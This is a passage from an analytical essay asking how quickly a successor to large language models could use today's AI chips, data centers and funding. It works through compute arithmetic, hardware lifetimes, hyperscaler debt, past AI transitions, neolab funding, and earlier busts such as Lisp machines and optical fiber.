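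A successor would need very little of this to match the largest training run in Epoch's estimates, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose its developers have 100,000 H100s that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40% of peak speed. Together these chips deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

Those 100,000 chips are 0.5% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and 0.6% to 0.8% of those in operation. At its planned size, Colossus 2 could do the same run in about ten days.

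The table shows what happens if the successor makes worse use of the chips and its developers still want to finish in 145 days.

| Share of peak speed achieved | H100s needed | Share of all sold by end of 2025 | Share of those in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| 4% | 1 million | 5% | 6% to 8% |
| 0.4% | 10 million | 50% | 63% to 83% |

A frontier lab could still run a method that is ten times less efficient than an LLM on current chips, since Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A method a hundred times less efficient would take most of the world's accelerators, and its developers would have to find a more efficient version or a better chip. A brain-like method might not need that many accelerators even if it ran at a thousandth of their peak speed, because by most estimates it would need far less than 5 × 10^26 operations.

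The fleet is still growing quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, though not all of this goes on AI. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

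Much of the future growth is already under contract. Singh reports in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms* that at the end of June the same four companies had around $2.3 trillion in purchase and lease commitments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Unless companies cancelled these agreements, buildings and equipment would keep arriving for some time after LLMs stalled.

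### How long the hardware would last

A successor could use the chips only if it arrived within their useful life, which Singh puts at about five years for AI hardware. Suppose the stock of chips triples every year until LLMs stall and everybody stops buying. Two-thirds of the chips would then be less than a year old. If each works for exactly five years, 89% would still be running three years after the stall, 67% after four years and none after five.

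The real decline would be more gradual, and investors disagree about how long chips last. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, believes that the big technology companies assume overly long chip lives and will therefore understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doubts that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that the accounting could be wrong, or the investment could have failed to pay off, even if old chips still work.

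A successor's developers would need the chips to work and to be worth the electricity. An old accelerator does less computing per watt than a new one, so an owner who is short of power has good reason to scrap it early. The same owner might keep it running for years during a slump, when there is power to spare.

A successor could take years to arrive. Alexander's rule of thumb puts the median wait for an advance on the scale of the transformer at nine years. Hardly any accelerator in use today would still be worth running by then, so the chips available to a successor would be those that companies bought during the plateau. Epoch AI points out that the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat. But if spending collapsed, for instance because companies that borrowed to build could not repay their lenders, most of the chip overhang would disappear within about five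 years.

Buildings, grid connections, substations and cooling plant last much longer than servers, often fifteen years or more, and almost any successor that ran on electronic chips could use them. In late 2025, Alphabet described its spending on technical infrastructure as roughly 60% servers and 40% everything else. At that split, up to $40 billion of every $100 billion would still be useful after the servers wore out. The true figure is somewhat lower because the 40% includes networking equipment, which also ages quickly and suits the regular exchanges of LLM training better than the scattered messages of a brain-like system.

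Existing buildings would save more time than their share of the cost suggests, because a very large data center takes two to three years to build but much less time to fill. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Chips with very different power and cooling needs would take longer to install. But a successor that could not use any existing GPUs could still use sites that would otherwise take years to plan and connect.

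### Whether anyone would have chips to spare

In 2026 very few chips or data centers would be free for a successor. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. The high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need was scarce, and so was power for new sites. Microsoft's spending plan fell by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while revenue at its cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%.

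Demand for chips to run language models would not necessarily end if the models stopped improving, because people would go on using the ones they had. A developer of something new would therefore compete with paying customers for the same machines.

Training a successor would probably not have to displace those customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about equally between research and serving users. That leaves around 870,000 for research, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of them would occupy 11% of the research chips. A lab that no longer gained much from bigger LLMs would have an obvious reason to give up that many. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had between 1 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents and could probably make a similar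 choice.

An outsider would find it harder to get the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it keeps its chips for years. But capacity can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A small company with a convincing result and a rich backer could make the same kind of deal. Colossus 1 could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

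The five leading labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of those in operation. The rest served smaller AI companies, open LLMs that anyone can run, and uses such as recommender systems, which took about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch warns that the share left to others may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A successor that appeared then would depend much more on whether one or two firms were willing to switch.

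Running many copies would strain the chip supply far more than training would, and whether they displaced current uses would depend on the cost of each copy. A copy that needed 10^15 FLOP per second of dense arithmetic would occupy two and a half H100s, which would cost $7.50 an hour at $3 per chip. If it could do the work of a skilled professional, its owner could outbid almost any current user of those chips, and LLM services would shrink. A brain-like copy that filled the memory of 7,500 H100s would cost $22,500 an hour, and few jobs would justify taking the chips from existing customers.

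## How quickly earlier new methods took up the compute that existed

A lab can own enough chips for a successor and still take years to use them. Since 2012, three new methods have arrived when far more computing power was available than their inventors had used: deep learning on GPUs, the transformer, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. How long developers took to use that power is the best test of Alexander's premise, in Astral Codex Ten, that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent on a scale-up that nobody has to repeat.

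### Deep learning after 2012

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, using about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. In late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go, used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 300,000 times as much. OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, calculated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months over this period. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in step with cheaper computers, and at that rate it would have grown only about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

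The 3.4-month doubling time depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, which used far more compute than anything else of their time. Later datasets with many more systems give a doubling time closer to six months. Hardware improves more slowly than that, so most of the growth must have come from other sources.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that Moore's law would have improved hardware efficiency 11-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the chips that trained AlphaGo Zero were about 11 times better value than AlexNet's, the remaining factor of roughly 27,000 in compute came from using more chips for longer. A rough check on spending gives a similar answer. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000 new, and OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Taking $5 million, that is 5,000 times as much, and AlphaGo Zero trained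 for 40 days, about seven times as long as AlexNet, which gives a combined factor of about 36,000.

So deep learning grew mostly by taking up money and hardware that were already available in 2012. The chips were on sale to gamers, and any large company could have bought thousands of them. "Idle capacity" is not quite the right name for this, since the chips were not sitting unused in a data center.

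Companies did not do so because few people knew how to make many chips work on one network. From 2012 to 2014 most notable results used one to eight GPUs, because software for using more was uncommon. From 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100, but splitting each batch of training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. After that, researchers found ways to train on very large batches and to search automatically over network designs, and Google's TPUs and faster links between chips raised the limits further. Go was especially easy to spread across many chips, because thousands of them can play separate games at once. The frontier labs now have this knowledge, so a successor within deep learning would not have to wait for it, though a method outside deep learning might.

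Some observers doubted that compute could keep growing this fast. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Carey examined how soon experiments would become unaffordable at this rate of growth. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019), Garfinkel argued that if compute had grown faster than people realized, each extra unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would end sooner. Growth did slow in the short run. GPT-3, in May 2020, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. Garfinkel's doubts about the returns have held up less well, since GPT-3 and the models after it gained a great deal from extra compute.

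Deep learning also became more efficient as it grew. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy on the same image-recognition test, a halving every 16 months. At that rate, researchers would need about 13 years to close the thousandfold gap that Greenblatt allows for between a first brain-like algorithm and the brain, so spare hardware would matter a great deal to a crude early version.

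### From the transformer to GPT-3

The transformer paper of June 2017 included a training run that OpenAI counted at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used 20,000 times as much four months later, so the transformer arrived with a large compute overhang, meaning that far more compute was available than it used. Go is an unusual task, but much larger models had also been trained on text. OpenAI estimates that Google's neural translation system of 2016, an older kind of network, took nearly 900 times as much compute as the transformer run.

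Hardware that could train a large text model existed even earlier. The blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 10^21 FLOP, and that the supercomputer BlueGene/L could have done it in a few weeks. IBM built BlueGene/L for $290 million, and it was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. The estimate assumes that the machine could have run such a network near its rated speed, which is doubtful, and nobody had invented the transformer then. But even if training had taken ten times as long, a lack of computing power does not explain why GPT-2 appeared only in 2019.

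The table shows how OpenAI's models grew from the transformer paper on. The last column gives the average number of months per tenfold increase since the previous system.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper (Google) | June 2017 | 8 × 10^18 | |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 8 × 10^19 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 10^21 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 6 |
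| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 2 × 10^25 | 15 |

In the first three years OpenAI scaled up faster and faster. If chips or money had been the limit, the early steps should have been the quickest, because they were so cheap. GPT-1 took a month on eight GPUs, and GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars when the largest projects were using millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Patel in May 2024 that he already believed in scaling and pretraining when OpenAI finished GPT-2, but was not sure they would revolutionize everything. He changed what he and his team worked on only after GPT-3. If even he needed that much persuading, it is not surprising that companies with more chips than OpenAI did not use them to train models to predict text.

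Practical work probably caused some of the delay, along with doubt. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, far too many for the memory of a single GPU, so engineers had to write software that split one model across many chips. They also had to collect and clean much more text. But other groups had worked out the basics of splitting a model by 2019, and preparing the text took only months.

Transformer runs took 35 months to grow from the size of the first result to about the size of the largest run of 2017. That is 4.6 tenfold increases in compute, averaging 7.6 months each, about twice the three to four months that the earlier calculation assumed for a successor.

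### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

After GPT-3 had used up the spare compute, training compute grew more slowly. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much as GPT-3 and finished training 27 months later, which works out to a little over sixfold growth a year. From then on, each larger model needed chips and money that AI companies did not yet have.

Getting from GPT-3 to ChatGPT took more than additional compute. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT was built on, finished training at the beginning of 2022. His team spent most of that year turning it into a conversational assistant, and gave it to friends and family for a while before the public release in November. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before anyone outside had used ChatGPT. Its first versions occasionally gave amazing answers, but they also made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers, and OpenAI did not release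 it until March 2023. People at OpenAI were so impressed by GPT-4 that they "forgot about chat for a little while".

Most of this work was post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model how to behave. When Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with the tools that OpenAI sold to outsiders, Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but only with reinforcement learning or several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers. The chat format helped too, because the people who wrote and judged the training examples had a much clearer idea of what a helpful assistant should do than of how to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way".

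The five and a half years from the transformer paper to ChatGPT therefore divide into about 35 months in which transformers scaled up to the compute that already existed, about 20 months until GPT-3.5 was ready, and about ten months of work on chat. Alexander is right that scaling up took most of the time, and that a successor could skip the middle period, when companies had to wait for bigger clusters.

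The first 35 months are less certain. No one was waiting for hardware then, so having the hardware now does not remove the cause of the delay. But everybody in the field now knows that scaling up can work. A lab that saw a new method improve steadily over three or four small sizes would commit to the next size much faster than OpenAI did in 2018. It would still have to see that improvement first, though, and it would be comparing the new method with LLMs that had been refined for a decade, whereas in 2017 the transformer only had to beat the translation systems of the day.

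The ten months of chat work matter less for judging danger, because a lab can have a very capable system before it has one that is pleasant to talk to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in August 2022.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The most recent transition was also the quickest. It became public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with a long stage of reinforcement learning on difficult problems.

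Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) examines how much compute the reasoning stage of training used. OpenAI had said that o3, released four months after o1, took ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage, but it published no absolute figure. The Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed more about its R1 model, which scored about as well as o1. Epoch estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch therefore expected reasoning training to match the largest runs within about a year if its compute kept growing tenfold every few months, and then to slow to the general pace of about fourfold a year.

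Reinforcement learning seems to have reached the scale of pretraining within months. In *Grok 4* (2025), its 9 July announcement of the model, xAI claims that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this was ten times the compute xAI used for the same stage of Grok 3. The "pretraining scale" claim is the company's own and gives no total for compute, but it is in line with Epoch's forecast.

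If o1 used about as much compute in this stage as R1, and Grok 4 used at least 10^26 FLOP, compute for this stage grew about 160-fold in ten months, or tenfold every 4.5 months. xAI already had the chips, but says it also needed new infrastructure and algorithms that made training six times more efficient, and a "massive data collection effort" to find problems with checkable answers outside mathematics and coding. Epoch had expected a shortage of suitable problems to be one of the main obstacles.

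Ten months is too short if one counts from the discovery. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and the earliest version of o1 on one of OpenAI's published charts used four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. According to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), the company's reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300. Counting from 2023, it took between one and a half and two and a half years to reach Grok 4. Labs no longer publish their best ideas early, so much of a future successor's scale-up could also be over before outsiders learned that the method existed.

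The method raised test scores immediately, which helps explain its rapid uptake. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's older models to their test scores, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and model families, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, while the method probably added less than 20% to training compute. Epoch thinks this is plausibly a bigger gain than the transformer brought, at least on these tests. The estimate is rough, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and roughly half of the gain in Anthropic's models came from letting the model think longer when it answers.

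Reasoning models could also start from a finished language model, which a distant successor could not do. R1's reinforcement learning took so little compute because DeepSeek had already pretrained the base model. Nvidia and Microsoft used even less. Reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the base model's compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, partly because both models had first been trained on examples of reasoning that other companies' models had generated.

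Reinforcement learning also used up its easy gains in catching up with the compute frontier. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's charts that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 10,000 improves a model as much as multiplying the compute used for answering by 100. He concludes that the scale-ups of 2024 and 2025 were possible only because they began from a very low base, and that more of them would soon be impractical. Epoch's index kept rising through 2026, so either the labs have found other ways to improve their models or Ord's estimate is too pessimistic. Either way, the labs could not repeat the jump from a small fraction of the compute frontier to the whole of it.

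### Architectures that grew without displacing the transformer

Two alternatives to the usual transformer language model have had the same chips available to them and have not taken over.

Researchers published Mamba, a small state-space model, in December 2023. Only four months later, in March 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, a commercial model with 52 billion parameters that alternates Mamba layers with transformer layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next took the same mixed approach in 2025 with a related design. In a personal blog post, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach lists both among the hybrids in production and puts their throughput at three times the usual.

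The main attraction of state-space layers is throughput, because companies pay to run their models every day. OpenAI spent $2.3 billion on running models in 2024, according to Dubach. If a design is cheaper to run but no more capable, a lab has good reason to borrow the useful part of it but little reason to start again. Labs had already done this with "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Dubach reports that over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use it. Most of those models are still transformers. State-space layers look set to follow the same path in 2026, as a component of hybrids that keep some of the transformer's attention layers.

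Diffusion language models took longer to grow. Researchers at Stanford showed a small one, Diffusion-LM, in May 2022. LLaDA, from Renmin University and Ant Group, was the first in open research to come near the performance of ordinary language models of its size, in February 2025. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest runs of the time. Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Developers promote diffusion language models mainly for their speed, and the approach remained a minority one in 2026. The big labs disclose little about their architectures, but none has described its flagship model as a diffusion model.

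Hardware did not hold back either alternative. Both stayed small compared with the transformer because they offered a cheaper or faster way to do what transformers already did. They suggest that being good is not enough for a new method to attract the largest clusters. But we can infer little from them about what would happen if LLMs plateaued, because a successor that could do what LLMs can't would give labs abilities they could not get by adding a few layers to a transformer.

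### Stalls in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, considers what would happen if governments banned progress in AI for some years while chips kept improving, then lifted the ban. If there were an overhang, progress would jump back towards its old trend line. Heninger looked for that pattern in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies, and concluded that there were no good examples.

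The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, stopped with the Second World War, and made no significant progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to its old trend, before stalling again. Air forces and airlines had paid for better engines during the long pause, and racing cars made up almost none of the demand. AI chips differ because AI companies are among their main customers.

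Most of the other graphs showed either no clear trend or a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower. Sudden leaps by a technology were uncommon, and growth had usually been speeding up before they happened.

Heninger was looking for stalls with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, but he also found two good examples of stalls that came from inside the technology, as a plateau in LLMs would. In optical fiber, the product of capacity and distance grew steadily, paused, and then rose fast enough to rejoin the earlier trend, where it stayed for at least another decade. Each earlier generation of fiber had come from one significant design change, but the fourth needed three that only worked together, which took longer and produced a bigger jump. Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern between 1920 and 2010. Progress slowed when existing designs gave diminishing returns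 and sped up after physicists invented new ones.

These two cases support Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument that a late breakthrough tends to be abrupt. If a successor to LLMs needs several missing pieces at the same time, the years before it could look like the pause in fiber, with little visible progress until all the pieces are in place. The cases are weaker evidence about the effect of inherited resources, because the fast growth came from the new designs and Heninger gives no sign that stockpiled equipment or money contributed much.

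These cases also can't be used to estimate how often a stalled technology recovers, because Heninger was searching for graphs that caught up and would not have noticed a technology that stayed stuck. He thinks a technical stall followed by a new paradigm is possible for AI, but treats it as separate from the effects of a ban.

### What the past pace implies for a successor

The table compares the transitions in AI. For the first three methods, a "large run" is one about as big as the largest of its day or, for the transformer, the largest of the year it appeared. The last two methods never had a run that large.

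| Method | First result | First large run | Months between | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning on GPUs | AlexNet, late 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, late 2017 | About 60 | Software and methods for using many chips at once |
| Transformer language models | Transformer paper, June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 35 | Doubt that scaling text prediction would pay; software for splitting models across chips |
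| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 (work began in 2023) | Grok 4, July 2025 | 10 (about 18 to 30 from the start of work) | Problems with checkable answers; training efficiency |
| State-space hybrids | Mamba, December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 (well below the frontier) | 4 | Cheaper to run, but no new abilities |
| Diffusion language models | Diffusion-LM, May 2022 | LLaDA, February 2025 (about a thousandth of the frontier) | 33 | Faster to run, but no new abilities |

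The first three rows give a better basis for the earlier calculation than the guess of three to four months per tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase took about 11 months for deep learning, 7.6 for the transformer and about 4.5 for reasoning. A successor that started at 10^22 FLOP and had to grow 50,000-fold would need 4.3 years at deep learning's pace, three years at the transformer's or 21 months at reasoning's. Without inherited chips, it would need 6.7 years.

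How quickly a successor would take up existing compute depends on how much it differs from today's systems. Reasoning training began with a finished LLM, so its pace is a good guide only to a new way of training existing models.

The transformer is the closest precedent for a new deep-learning architecture. Such a successor should take up the available compute in less than the transformer's three years, because people already know that large networks can be worth the money, and the software for training them exists. Based on the record, a year and a half to two years seems reasonable to me, though that leaves little time to solve problems that appear only at large sizes.

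Past transitions are the weakest guide to a method outside deep learning. The nearest case is 2012, when researchers had suitable chips but took five years to learn how to use them together. There are now far more engineers, and they have better tools, but their chips might suit the method badly. A fair guess is that the method would take three to four years to use the largest clusters, if it needs them at all. None of these transitions tests Byrnes's view that it would not need them, though in each one the early versions became much more capable with more compute, as Greenblatt expects of a successor.

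People still talk about all of these methods. In the same years, researchers proposed many others that looked promising in small experiments but never grew beyond them, and nobody knows how many might have succeeded at larger scale if a lab had run them on spare chips.

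## Whether money and researchers would move to a successor or leave the field

A lab will run an untried method on spare chips only if somebody pays for it and somebody knows how to do it, and a plateau in language models would put both in doubt. Money and staff might move to new methods, as Alexander expects when he predicts that the large labs would be back on trend within months. A successor would then start with nearly everything that companies had built for LLMs. Or investors might decide that AI had disappointed them and withdraw, and researchers might take jobs elsewhere. A successor would then start with aging machines and a scattered workforce, and scaling it up could take years longer than one would expect from the number of chips.

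Whether money would move to a successor depends largely on how companies fund their computing. A company that builds out of profits can switch its machines to a new approach and carry on, but one that has borrowed must keep paying its lenders, whatever its researchers think of that approach.

### How companies pay for the data centers

Until 2026 the largest cloud companies could pay for most of their building with cash from their operations. Some no longer can. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet's operating cash fell $9.1 billion short of its spending. Companies borrow to cover such gaps. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion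 in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Amazon could keep building without borrowing, though more slowly. If it spent only the cash its operations generated, its capital spending would fall by about 45%, to roughly $170 billion a year. Much of that cash comes from shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud services, which a plateau in LLMs would not obviously hurt.

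Other obligations do not yet count as debt. A hyperscaler often leases a data center that another company builds, and the rent it has promised stays off its balance sheet until the lease begins. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, plus more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Meta alone has disclosed about $347 billion of future leases, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

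Smaller cloud companies, or "neoclouds", depend much more heavily on debt. A neocloud borrows to buy chips, rents them to an AI lab or a hyperscaler on a multi-year contract, and repays the loan from the rent. The chipmaker is paid on delivery, so the lender bears the risk that the customer stops paying. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had about $35.6 billion of debt in mid-2026 and spent about 25% of its second-quarter revenue on interest. These figures are from the investment researchers IO Fund, cited in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. Chipmakers bear some risk too, because Nvidia has the option to guarantee up to $125 billion of such deals.

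Some data center leases will far outlast the hardware installed in them, which could help a successor. Oracle has signed $288 billion of data center leases that have not started, with terms of 15 to 19 years, while Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) estimates that AI hardware lasts four to six years. Oracle would have to refill those buildings about three times to use them for the full terms. A company that owes rent on a building until the 2040s has a strong reason to keep it in use, and may not much care whether the hardware runs LLMs.

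### What would happen if the lenders withdrew

If demand for AI computing fell, the owners of the neoclouds and their lenders would lose money first. The Federal Reserve lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks among those that could lose money. A working paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, described in Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, models how the trouble might spread. Loans to separate projects can look independent but rely on rent from the same few tenants, so one missed payment can hurt several lenders at once. When the two economists removed these links from their stress scenario, private losses fell by about 30%. They also found that substantial equity backs the companies' existing exposures, and they did not estimate how likely the scenario was.

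Lenders had become wary by November 2026, even though there was no sign of a plateau. Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others for *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, and all of them said that raising money for data centers had become significantly harder than it was a few months earlier. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from under 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% by November, and at least 18 riskier financings had double-digit yields. Investors were particularly worried about contracts that let a tenant cancel if a site is a few months late. Some of the capacity on order could therefore disappear quickly if tenants lost interest, although large companies were still raising tens of billions of dollars a week.

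After a default, the chips pass to creditors, who sell them or rent them out for whatever they can get, and that could help a successor's developers. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s for 145 days would cost about $1 billion at $3 an hour per chip, but about $260 million if a bust cut rents by three-quarters. A small company with a good idea could then afford a training run as big as the largest of 2025, provided it had kept its own funding.

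The bargain would last only until those chips wore out, so it would not help a successor that arrived a decade after the plateau.

### Lisp machines and optical fiber

Two earlier busts left very different things behind.

In the first half of the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment's XCON chose the parts for customers' computer orders. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, workstations that Symbolics and a few other firms designed for the programming language LISP. Their processors were good at following chains of linked symbols and tracking the type of each data item. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs well enough for much less money. Expert systems also disappointed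 their buyers because they were costly to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover. H. P. Newquist, in his history *The Brain Makers* (1994), counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993.

Lisp machines did not help neural networks, the method that eventually succeeded. They were not designed for the fast multiplication that neural networks need. They were also obsolete by the time AlexNet appeared, a quarter of a century after the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987.

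The telecom bust went differently. In the late 1990s American companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, expecting internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. Most of the fiber sat unused when the money ran out. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million. The cables still worked, and the new owner did not have to earn back what they had cost. Engineers could also raise a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. The investors lost their money, but the network remained and later provided cheap capacity for online video and cloud computing.

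The Federal Reserve has compared the present boom with the telecom boom. The comparison seems apt for borrowing, but as a guide to what would survive, it fits the buildings much better than the chips.

| Equipment | Useful life | Use to what came next |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines | A few years, until ordinary workstations caught up | None for neural networks |
| Optical fiber | 25 years or more | Carried the internet traffic of the 2000s and 2010s under new owners |
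| AI accelerators | Four to six years | Large, if a successor suits them and arrives in time |
| Data center buildings and power connections | 15 years or more | Large for almost any successor that runs on electronic chips |

Companies buy accelerators for one kind of AI, as they once bought Lisp machines, but accelerators are more versatile and far more numerous. A successor to LLMs would have to be quite unusual to benefit as little from them as neural networks did from Lisp machines.

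In his study of stalled technologies for AI Impacts, Heninger suggests that venture capital can leave a field and return quickly, while talent does both more slowly. Students who expect a long pause choose other careers, people already in the field start to think about leaving, and a company that later wants them back has to recruit them again. He was writing about a government ban, and calls this part of his argument speculative. A technical stall would probably disrupt the workforce less, because companies would still need engineers to run and sell their existing LLMs, and people would be free to try something else.

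### The money already behind other approaches

Some investors funded new labs without waiting for a plateau. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that researchers had founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, by Radical Ventures, a venture firm that owns stakes in several such labs, uses a broader definition and counts more than 40 labs with over $40 billion. It puts the total for the frontier labs at nearly $400 billion, so the neolabs have roughly 6% to 10% as much.

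Six of the best-known neolabs had raised about $13.7 billion between them by early December 2026.

| Lab | Raised | What it is betting on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | $8 billion | A new line of research that it keeps secret |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | Systems that learn how the physical world works |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn by trial and error in simulators |
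| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2 billion | Training with less data and getting more out of each chip |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | AI agents that do AI research |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Automating machine learning, science and engineering |

Some of these sums are firmer than others. Discovery Loop announced its own, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Mirendil announced both of its rounds, $200 million in June (SiliconANGLE, *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI*, 2026) and $1 billion in November (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026). City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* gives the Ineffable figure. Bloomberg reported the $1 billion that Flapping Airplanes raised in October (Rojas, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple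 dozen staff*, 2026), and the lab had raised $180 million in January.

SSI's total includes a July investment from Nvidia. Neither company has disclosed its size, though NVIDIA (2026) called it substantial. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) bases its figure on one unnamed source, although Bloomberg reported the same amount. The AMI Labs figure is the least certain. Ámbito's *Neolabs* puts it at around $1 billion, and Radical Ventures lists the company among those that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round.

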